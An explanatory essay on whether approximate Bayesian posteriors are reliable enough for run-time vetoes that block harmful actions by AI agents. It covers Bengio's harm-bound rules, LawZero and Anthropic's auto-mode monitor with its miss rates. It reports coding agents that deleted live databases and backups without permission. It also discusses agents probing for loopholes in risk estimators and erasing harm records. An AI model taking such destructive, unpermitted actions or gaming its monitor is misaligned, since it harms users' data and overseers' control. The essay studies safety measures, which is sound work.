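# Are approximate Bayesian posteriors in large networks reliable enough to veto harmful actions?

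## What a probabilistic veto does and what it needs from a posterior

A probabilistic veto is a safety rule for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running commands and calling other services. Before an action runs, a second model, the harm estimator, estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and the veto blocks the action if that probability is too high. Its advocates want the estimate to come from a Bayesian posterior, which gives the probabilities of rival explanations of the world given the data. Large neural networks only approximate this posterior, so the veto's usefulness depends on how good the approximation is.

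### One deletion, step by step

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should do no harm. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a block of cloud storage. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and used it to send a single delete command to the hosting company, Railway. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The storage turned out to hold the live database, and the backups were deleted with it, all in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent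 Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway says it has since restored the data. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, losing data on more than 1,200 executives.

A veto between Cursor and Railway would first send the delete command to the harm estimator, along with its context: the user's request, the agent's actions so far, and what is known about the storage. The operator has already named the harm, such as permanent loss of customer data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) represents harm as a yes-or-no variable H, so the estimator returns the probability that H = 1 given the context and the proposed action. The veto then compares this probability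 with a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the veto lets the command through to Railway at an estimate of 5% and blocks it at 27%.

A blocked agent still has a task to finish, so the veto needs a fallback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one already in use, though the veto there is not presented as Bayesian. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether to allow each risky command. When it blocks one, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a human. If there is no human to call, it ends the process.

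### Where the number comes from

The right estimate for the PocketOS command depended on whether the storage served only the test copy (the "test only" hypothesis) or the live system as well (the "shared" hypothesis). The agent did not know which was true. The figures that follow are invented.

The prior is the weight each hypothesis gets before the evidence. Suppose "test only" starts at 95% and "shared" at 5%, and that deletion does permanent harm with probability 1% under "test only" and 90% under "shared". The average probability of permanent harm is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 5.5%, and the veto releases the command.

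Then a log entry shows that the storage took steady writes all night, while nobody was using the test copy. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis, say 10% under "test only" and 80% under "shared". Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.095 and 0.040, and dividing each product by their sum gives the posterior, about 70% for "test only" and 30% for "shared". The posterior predictive is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Here it is about 27%, so the veto blocks the command. "Test only" is still more than twice as likely as "shared", so an estimator that kept only the most likely hypothesis would have given 1% and allowed the command.

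In symbols, with τ for a hypothesis (the papers say "theory"), D for the data and x for the context and action together:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′)

P(H = 1 | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

The first sum runs over all the rival hypotheses τ′, the second over all τ. The calculation is simple with two hypotheses, but a harm estimator for a general-purpose agent faces far more than anyone could list, and somebody has to choose their priors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, favour short explanations. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. They concede that the choice of description language matters and remains open.

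Averaging is only one way to use a posterior. Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare it to a vote in a committee where one unknown member has the right theory. If that member is in the minority, the vote goes the wrong way, so they derive bounds on harm using whichever still-plausible theory assigns harm the highest probability.

### Ignorance and chance

A migration script that corrupts the database 27 times in 100, because of timing that nobody can predict, also has a harm probability of 27%. Reading logs won't change that figure, because the outcome depends on chance. The 27% for the deletion is mostly epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, and asking Railway for a list of the systems using that storage would move it to about 1% or about 90%. The agent's fallback for the deletion should therefore be to check first. Checking won't help with the migration, so there the agent should take a backup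 or not run the script.

If a single network outputs 27% for both commands, the operator can't tell them apart. The commands differ only in how the estimates vary across hypotheses, which give 1% and 90% for the deletion but all give 27% for the migration.

That is the favorable case, because it assumes the network has learned the right average. Ordinary training does little to ensure this. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that when two explanations fit the training data equally well, standard objectives score a network as highly for putting all its belief in one as for dividing it between them. If an action is harmful under one explanation and safe under the other, the network may arbitrarily settle on either with full confidence. Two networks trained on the same data could then give 1% and 90% as the probability that the same deletion is harmful, and neither number would indicate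 any doubt.

A language model's probabilities also differ from the ones a veto needs. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build an estimator of this kind, notes that these probabilities are for the next piece of text. A model may therefore give "safe to delete" a high probability after such a command because engineers often write it there, even if the storage is shared.

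### Calibration, misses and false alarms

An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of the actions it rates at 10%, about 10% turn out harmful. The usual summary is expected calibration error. One sorts N predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability p and the observed frequency f, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number n of predictions in it:

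ECE = Σ (n / N) × |p − f|

A calibration error of zero means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies perfectly. A miss is a harmful action that the veto lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks. An operator can learn little about either from calibration error. To illustrate, three imaginary estimators each assess the same 10,000 proposed actions, 100 of them harmful, with a veto threshold of 2%. Calibration error is computed with a separate bin for each distinct output.

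| Estimator | What it outputs | ECE | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1% for every action | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Timid | 0.2% for each harmful action, 0.1% for each harmless one | 0.011 | 100 | 0 |
| Sharp | 90% for 110 actions, of which 99 are harmful; about 0.01% for the rest | about 0 | 1 | 11 |

The flat estimator is perfectly calibrated but useless, because no threshold can separate actions that all have the same score. The timid estimator ranks every harmful action above every harmless one, so a threshold of 0.15% would separate them perfectly, but an operator who takes its probabilities at face value would miss every harmful action. It understates the probability of harm for those actions by a factor of 500, yet its calibration error is only 0.011 because harmless actions make up 99% of the weight. When harm is rare, a low calibration error is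 therefore almost no evidence that the veto works.

Calibration also depends on what the model is predicting, a point the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues takes from earlier work on eliciting knowledge from AI systems. A model's predictions of what people would say about an action can be perfectly calibrated and still be misleading about whether the action is harmful, because people are sometimes mistaken and sometimes lie.

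Anthropic has measured real miss and false-alarm rates for a deployed veto. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 genuine commands from its own staff. The veto missed 17% of 52 genuine cases in which the agent had overstepped, but that is only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A quick first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, missed only 6.6% of the same cases but had an 8.5% false-alarm rate. The slower second stage removes most of the false alarms but also allows some harmful actions that the first stage blocked. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A better harm probability would not fix that by itself, unless the specified harm included acting without permission.

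These numbers are decent compared with how people perform. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their routine approval prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic veto blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the PocketOS deletion was such a change.

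### Guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and LawZero

The probabilistic version of the veto grew out of guaranteed safe AI, a research programme described by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence about the next million only if the roads and other drivers stay the same. The researchers want a quantitative guarantee as well as tests. It would be built from a world model (a mathematical account of what the system's actions do to the world), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which checks the model against the specification and returns a proof or a bound on the risk. For PocketOS, the world model would cover which systems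 use which storage, the specification would rule out permanent loss of customer data, and the verifier would calculate how likely the delete command was to violate that specification.

On the programme's own scale, Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need at least an 8. They give a 6 to probabilistic inference that becomes exact only with unlimited computing power.

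Bengio, a co-author of that paper, took up the run-time check in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. It describes existing safety tests as spot checks, which may miss what happens under other conditions and which an AI system might recognise as tests, and proposes estimating risk afresh for every action instead. The 2025 paper then set out Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, with guarding other AI systems as one of its main uses. It would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models for the job, while the full version would be trained from scratch.

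Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LawZero had 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian account from November 2026, gives the funding as $40 million, but the difference may only reflect the exchange rate. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, evidence on whether approximate posteriors can support a veto therefore has to come from other networks.

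Advocates of a separate estimator argue that training the agent to behave itself causes problems. Rewarding a model for the effects of its outputs, including their effect on the people who rate them, teaches it to steer towards certain outcomes, and nobody fully controls which ones. A predictor scored only against a fixed body of data has no such incentive. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* compares this predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, adds that the part of the system that invents hypotheses may be misleading or even self-serving, so long as a neutral estimator judges what it produces. Advocates also hope that more computing will bring the estimator closer to the true posterior, whereas it would give an agent with bad goals more capacity to pursue them.

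This is a good argument about motive, but it applies much less to error. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's formal safety case, explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. Yet the PocketOS deletion, as described, can be explained without a hidden goal. The agent guessed wrong about a block of storage, and a perfectly disinterested estimator with the same gap in its knowledge could have done the same.

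### What the veto demands of the posterior

The estimator has to be accurate about rare harms, where the decision can depend on a hypothesis with a small probability. In the worked example, "shared" began at 5%. If it had begun at 0.1%, the same log entry would have left the harm estimate below 2%, and the command would have gone through. An approximation that drops the unlikely hypothesis is worse, because no later evidence can bring it back. There is also little data to correct these errors. If one command in 10,000 destroys something, a log of 10,000 commands contains about one example.

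It also has to work in unfamiliar situations. A true posterior becomes less certain there, because the data leave many hypotheses plausible and their predictions differ. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods instead tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations, which they expect the use of powerful AI to create.

Finally, the estimates have to stay accurate on actions chosen by an agent that is trying to get them approved. Bengio lists this among the open problems, asking how to make sure the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". Anthropic already withholds the agent's explanations from its veto so that the agent cannot use them to get a bad command approved. The problem can arise even without scheming. An agent that tries another route after every refusal will keep going until some command's estimated risk is low enough to pass, either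 because the command is safe or because the estimate is wrong.

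## What each veto rule guarantees when the posterior is exact

An exact posterior would remove approximation error, but the veto would still have to reach a single decision from many theories. In a 2024 paper that appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Bengio and colleagues assume that the posterior is available and work out what different ways of using it can guarantee. This is a large assumption, and a co-author who introduced Bengio's summary of the paper to an online forum agreed that obtaining the posterior and the harm estimates is the hard part. The results are still useful as an upper limit, since nobody should expect stronger guarantees from an approximate posterior than from an exact one.

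### Three rules and one action

Each theory τ gives a probability of harm, h(τ), for a proposed action. The rules differ in how they turn these probabilities into a single number to compare with the veto threshold.

The averaging rule uses the posterior predictive, Σ P(τ | D) h(τ), as in the deletion example.

The maximum-product rule selects the theory whose posterior times harm probability is largest. The veto uses that theory's harm probability, not the product.

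The credible-set rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The veto uses the highest harm probability under any theory in the set, so a smaller α admits more theories and makes the veto stricter.

Suppose three theories remain, with posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and they assign harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.9. The posterior-weighted average is 0.0009 + 0.004 + 0.018, or about 0.023. The largest of these products comes from the least likely theory, so the maximum-product rule returns that theory's harm probability, 0.9. With α = 0.05, the credible set includes the 8% theory, whose posterior is above the required 0.049, but excludes the 2% theory, whose posterior is below the required 0.05. With α = 0.01, the threshold for the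 2% theory falls to 0.01, so the set includes it too.

| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.023 | allow |
| Maximum-product | 0.9 | block |
| Credible set, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | allow |
| Credible set, α = 0.01 | 0.9 | block |

There is a good case for averaging when the decision concerns a single action and the posterior is trustworthy. An operator who finds a 2.3% risk too high can lower the threshold. The cautious rules instead address the possibility that the theory with 2% probability is true. If it is, the averaging rule would allow every action of this kind until new evidence arrived, and nine in ten of them would do harm.

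However, the credible set's estimate jumps from 5% to 90% when α drops to 0.02, although the evidence is the same. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (van Oosten and Wang, 2026), a paper on decisions and financial risk, constructs a smoother alternative. It allows a limited reweighting of the posterior towards the pessimistic theories and takes the worst average that results. If each theory's weight can grow at most tenfold, the 2% theory rises to 20% and the 8% theory to 80%, which gives an estimate of 22%. The effect of the reweighting disappears as the posterior concentrates on one theory.

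In LawZero's 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues use a different rule, which withholds an output if it raises the log-odds of harm too far above their level when the system abstains. If abstaining carries a 0.1% risk and acting carries 2.3%, acting multiplies the odds of harm by about 23.5. Comparing the two risks makes sense where doing nothing is also risky, but the estimates of harm still have to come from the posterior.

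### What independent data can guarantee

The averaging rule's guarantee holds across possible worlds. If the true theory were drawn at random from the prior, 2.3% of all actions rated at 2.3% would turn out harmful. But an agent acts in only one world, where the estimate can be wrong by as much as the total posterior weight on false theories. In the example, that weight is 0.98 if the true theory is the one with 2% of the posterior weight.

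For the maximum-product rule, Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee about the one true world. It requires that the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, that the theories form a countable list (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the true theory τ* has a prior above zero. A classical theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior on τ* tends to 1, so from some point on it exceeds every other theory's posterior. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product. From that point on,

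P(τ* | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) h(τ*)

The first step holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the rule's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The proof gives no date for that point, and an operator cannot tell whether it has passed. On average, each observation adds evidence for the true theory over a rival equal to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how differently they predict the data. This divergence is tiny when the theories disagree only about rare events. Suppose one command in 10,000 destroys data and a rival theory puts the rate at one in 100,000. The divergence is then about 0.00014 per command, and it takes roughly 33,000 commands to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the rival.

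The independence assumption is a bigger problem. An agent chooses each command based on the last one, so the source of the data keeps changing.

### The credible-set bound, step by step

The credible-set bound doesn't need independent data, and it holds from the start. The proof follows a single quantity, the inverse of the posterior on the true theory:

W(t) = 1 / P(τ* | first t observations)

W is large when the evidence so far has pointed away from the truth. After a new observation z, Bayes' rule multiplies W by a ratio. On top is the probability that the posterior predictive gave to z, written A(z), and below is the probability that the true theory gave to it, written T(z):

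W(t+1) = W(t) × A(z) / T(z)

The true theory generates the data, so z occurs with probability T(z). Taking the average over all possible z cancels that term:

E[W(t+1)] = W(t) × Σ T(z) × A(z) / T(z) = W(t) × Σ A(z) ≤ W(t)

The sum runs over the outcomes that the true theory allows, and the probabilities of any set of outcomes add up to at most 1. So W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

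This holds in the deletion example. Suppose "shared" is true and has a prior of 5%, so W starts at 20. A night of steady writes, which has probability 80% under "shared", raises the posterior on "shared" to about 30% and cuts W to 3.375. A quiet night, which has probability 20%, lowers the posterior to about 1.2% and raises W to 86.5. The average W after one night is 0.8 × 3.375 + 0.2 × 86.5, which is exactly 20.

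The next step uses an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price. If the price never rises on average, a buyer has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever seeing it reach 20 times what they paid, since otherwise they could profit on average by waiting to sell at that price. In general, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. W is the inverse of the posterior, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the true theory never falls below δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the theory's prior.

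It remains to connect this floor to the credible set. The running total in the definition of the set never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α belongs to the set. If α is below δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory belongs to the set at every step, and

h(τ*) ≤ the highest h(τ) in the credible set

for every action the agent proposes. A single δ covers the whole run, however long it lasts. The bound limits the probability of harm from each action, though, and small probabilities still add up over many actions.

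Suppose the three theories in the example each had a prior of one third. A 95% guarantee then needs α below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so α = 0.01 is small enough. Setting α = 0.05 supports a guarantee of just under 85%, and in the example it excludes the 2% theory.

The paper also gives a bound that doesn't use the credible set. It is the largest product divided by δ × P(τ*), which in the example is 0.018/0.0167, or about 1.08. The bound is useless here because no probability exceeds 1.

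### The price of a small prior

The operator doesn't know which theory is true, so they have to choose α without knowing that theory's prior. If the prior is one in a million and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 5 in 100 million. As many as 20 million theories could then each have enough posterior weight to enter the set, and a single one could block an action.

A prior of one in a million is also too high for a realistic theory. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory with that prior is roughly 20 bits long, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. A theory of what commands do to a company's servers would be far longer, so its prior and the permitted α would be far smaller.

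No proof can raise the lower bound on the true theory's posterior in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and probability 1 under a rival, and the two theories make the same predictions from then on. With probability δ, this observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about δ times its prior, and no later data can raise it.

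A small α causes false alarms. In the deletion example, a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. If the storage serves only the test copy, the veto will still block its deletion until about three quiet nights in a row have pushed "shared" below that level. That delay is reasonable when there are two theories and the evidence separates them. But a theory can fit every past observation and still predict disaster from any untried command. Past data never count against such a theory, so if its prior is high enough, the veto blocks new commands indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could supply the missing evidence by demonstrating harmless behaviour to the agent.

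### The exploding bandit

The paper tests the rules in a simulated world small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. An agent plays a bandit, a kind of slot machine with ten arms, and chooses one arm at each step for up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features add to its average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. Rewards vary randomly around the arm's average. If a reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set near the average they expected from the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends in a "death". The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, so seeking reward conflicts with safety by design. An episode also ends if the veto rejects all ten arms.

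The researchers compared the rules over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. They also included a cheating rule, which knows the true theory.

| Rule | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at low thresholds, frequent at 0.1 | Generally above averaging |
| Averaging | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally below cheating |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because the veto rejects almost everything |
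| Credible set, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes more | Similar to averaging, sometimes less |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it |
| Maximum-product | Few | Low |

The deaths under the cheating rule come from its threshold, since 25 pulls at a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the credible set needs α below about 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee, but a very small α made the veto reject almost everything. The theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1,024, so the settings that left the agent free to act in this experiment had little or no guarantee. The maximum-product rule was about as cautious as the credible set with a small α, even though the data were not independent and some of the theories could coincide.

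A separate run measured how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent pulled arms at random, with no veto and no deaths. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem requires, but this was because of the safer arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an underestimate. Calibration error can also look good overall while harm is underestimated for the dangerous arms.

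The experiment also tests the rules under very favourable conditions. The true theory is always on the list, its prior is never below 1 in 1,024, and the agent sees every reward, so it always knows whether harm occurred.

### When the true theory is missing

All the guarantees for the true world need realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, argues that confirming the list contains a theory accurate enough about harm, for an agent in open-ended use, would require confirming that the system's model of the world is adequate, and that anyone who could do that would already have what the veto is supposed to provide. The note also points out that the proofs need a countable list.

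Countability is a less serious problem. Computers store network weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, though so large that the prior probability of any one may be tiny. For continuous families of theories, *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) shows that in a broad class of density-estimation problems, the posterior fails to converge only if the prior encodes implausibly precise knowledge of the truth.

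The realizability objection is harder to answer. Realizability is slightly more than the credible-set bound needs, because the bound would also hold with a false theory that predicts the observations exactly as the true one does and never understates harm. Such a theory could exaggerate the danger or be wrong about things that nobody observes. But predicting the observations that well is very hard, and results with today's world models are mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested safeguards that use a model's predictions of what an agent's action will do. Relying more on those predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the safeguards could reduce the number of tasks completed.

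Bengio and colleagues' partial reply is that if the true theory is missing from the list and the data are independent, the posterior converges on the listed theories closest to it in KL divergence. Jewson (2026), reviewing the statistical literature in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes the same behaviour for standard models under regularity conditions. Jewson also warns that credible intervals then cover the right answer less often than they should, and that collecting more data generally doesn't help.

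The theory closest to the truth in KL divergence may be the wrong one for a veto to rely on. Suppose half of all commands run slowly and one in 1,000 destroys data. Theory A gives the correct probability of a slow command but puts data loss at one in 100,000. Theory B gives the correct probability of data loss but puts slow commands at 60%. A is closer to the truth, with a KL divergence of about 0.004 per command against 0.020 for B. After 10,000 commands, about ten will have destroyed data, compared with 0.1 expected under A. Yet if the two theories began with equal priors, the posterior would favour A by about 10^73 to 1, because speed provides evidence with every command and data loss rarely does. B would be far outside any usable credible set, and the veto would rely on a theory that understates the probability of data loss by a factor of 100.

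Grünwald and van Ommen point out in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"* that the closest theory need not be the best one for the quantity of interest. For example, a model that fits the mean best can predict the median badly. One remedy is to score theories by their error on the quantity of interest instead of by their fit to all the data. In the example of A and B, scoring only on data loss would favour B by about 5 × 10^15 to 1. However, the proofs above no longer apply to such a posterior. As Jewson notes, a general error score also has no natural scale, so someone has to decide how quickly the weights should shift as evidence arrives.

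### When more theories make things worse

If the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior may never settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and two theories, which put the chance of heads at 20% and 80%. The theories are equally wrong, but each head beyond the number of tails multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% theory by four. After 400 tosses, there is about a 65% chance that the posterior favours one of the theories by at least a million to one. Bengio and colleagues use a similar example to show why their convergence result needs the true theory, and prove that the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other. If only one of the theories implied that an action was harmful, a veto would keep switching between blocking and allowing it.

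In the published version of that report, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found a related failure in linear regression. Four variables influenced the outcome in their simulated data, and the posterior could spread over models with zero to 50 variables. Every model assumed the same noise level for all data points, but half the points had no noise, with all inputs and the outcome exactly zero. Although those points fit the correct model perfectly, they made the posterior shift to models with too many variables and overstate its accuracy. In the 2014 report, the average squared error stayed at about three times the best achievable level for the first 100 observations.

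The posterior recovered with enough data, but recovery took longer when the researchers raised the maximum from 50 variables to 100. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra models did no harm. A longer list of models can be worse than a short one if it still misses the truth. This is a risk in answering the realizability objection the obvious way, by lengthening the list until it must contain the truth.

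This happened because an average of many poor models predicted the data better than the best single model did. The average could approximate the uneven noise, which no single model allowed for. This is a particular problem for the credible-set rule, which evaluates theories one at a time. The averaging rule still benefits from the mixture's good overall predictions, but the example of A and B shows that such a mixture can estimate rare harm badly.

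Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to be difficult, and their regression experiments suggest rather than prove that the failure would persist with unlimited data and models. They also cite later work in which their repair did substantially better than standard Bayesian inference on several real data sets. The repair raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that the posterior is proportional to

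P(τ) × P(D | τ)^η

and the evidence counts for less. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries several values of η and picks the one for which theories drawn at random from the posterior best predict each next observation. It performed well in the experiments whether or not the models were correct.

In the three-theory example with equal priors, setting η = 0.5 changes the posteriors from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The average harm rises from 2.3% to 10.4%, so the averaging rule now blocks the action at a threshold of 0.1. The credible-set bound still holds if the true theory is on the list. A rival's likelihood ratio does not grow on average when raised to a power below 1, so W remains a supermartingale. The lower η also slows learning, which causes more false alarms.

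SafeBayes can also sometimes give an operator evidence against realizability, though no test can confirm that realizability holds. If SafeBayes chooses an η well below 1, something about the models is probably wrong. Lowering η would not save theory B, however, because it only slows the posterior's movement towards A.

Van Oosten and Wang propose a different safeguard, which takes the worst case over every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the model. A large enough divergence would include the truth that the model leaves out, but we can't tell from the data how large that is without some outside knowledge of how wrong the model might be.

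The other reply from Bengio and colleagues is to do without complete theories. A person weighing a dangerous decision thinks of a few specific ways it could go wrong, without modelling the whole world. For the deletion, it would be enough to consider that another system may use the storage. Bounds built on such partial theories might not need any single theory to be right about everything, but the paper leaves them as an open problem.

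### Tampering with the record of harm

Even with a complete list of theories, the estimator learns about harm from a record that may be inaccurate. Its definition of harm may also be vague, so Bengio and colleagues, in LawZero's 2026 safety case, have the posterior keep several interpretations of it. Data can help distinguish between these interpretations only if the record is accurate.

The 2024 paper compares two theories that differ only in what H = 1 means. In one, it means that harm occurred, and in the other, that the system recorded harm. As long as the record is accurate, the theories predict identical data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data arrives. An action that erases the record after harm occurs is harmful under the first theory and harmless under the second.

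The first time the record fails, the problem gets worse, because the data then come from the recording process and support the wrong theory. Suppose "harm occurred" has a posterior of 30% and "harm recorded" has 70%, and a real loss goes unrecorded. If "harm occurred" gave that outcome a probability of 1% and "harm recorded" gave it nearly 100%, the posterior on "harm occurred" falls to about 0.4%. At α = 0.01 it drops out of the credible set, and from then on no theory in the set gives the veto grounds to block erasing the log.

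The credible-set rule offers some protection before that happens. If α is small enough, the set very probably contains both theories as long as the record has never failed. If tampering also counts as harm under the "harm occurred" theory, the veto can block the first attempt. This works only if the rule detects the attempt, and it does nothing about honest mistakes. A loss that nobody notices affects the posterior in the same way as one the agent has concealed.

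## Approximating the posterior in a large network

All the veto rules above start from a posterior that nobody can calculate for a network of useful size. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each setting of the weights counts as a separate theory. For any one setting, a program can compute the prior, run the network over the data to get the likelihood, and multiply the two. To turn that product into a probability, the program would have to divide it by the sum of the products for every possible setting. If each weight could take only two values, a network with a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 settings, a number more than 300,000 digits long. Real weights can take many more values, and large language models have billions of weights.

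We can calculate how much more probable one setting of the weights is than another without computing the sum, because it cancels out of the ratio of their posteriors. Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, points out that the sum also drops out of the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log posterior fastest. Most approximations depend on one of these two facts.

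### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples networks from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape in which more probable weight settings lie lower. The program pushes the particle in a random direction, computes its path in small steps, and takes the end point as the next candidate. It then accepts or rejects the candidate using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated path. In an infinitely long run, each region would appear in the sample in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average prediction of the sampled networks would equal the posterior predictive.

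Each small step needs a gradient over the entire training set, so the method takes far too much computation for normal use. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used it to find out what the faster methods were approximating. On 512 of Google's TPU chips, they sampled the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier, given 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps. They ran three separate chains, discarding 50 samples from each as a warm-up and keeping 240, which gave them 720 networks. Including the warm-up, this took about 61 million passes through the training data.

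Even this run may have missed part of the posterior. A standard convergence test showed little difference between the chains for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but the chains clearly differed in some of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues accept that a sampler may never find a region that holds most of the posterior. Still, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, treats their study as the gold standard.

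Some samplers reduce computation by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of data and skipping the accept-or-reject step, which introduces some bias. In the same study, one of them produced 900 samples in 10,000 passes. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that such methods are now practical. If each chain starts from a trained network, sampling takes about as long as training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They list successes on image networks with 11 million to 73 million weights, and one experiment that sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in the language model Llama 3. The sampled model was much better at recognising unfamiliar text, though slightly worse at predicting English.

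The heavy computation now happens at run time, because every sampled network has to process every input. Sommer and Rügamer say a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from a single network, and a veto would need such a prediction before each action. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network.

### Methods built around one trained network

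Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions over the weights, usually an independent bell curve for each weight (the "mean-field" version), and adjusts the centres and widths to maximise

E_q[log P(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ P(θ))

where θ stands for the weights, q for the simple distribution and P(θ) for the prior. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises straying from the prior. Maximising the whole expression is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from q to the posterior. At each step the program draws weights from q, measures their fit on a batch of data, and moves the centres and widths along the gradient. On small networks, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that this took about 100 times fewer operations than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

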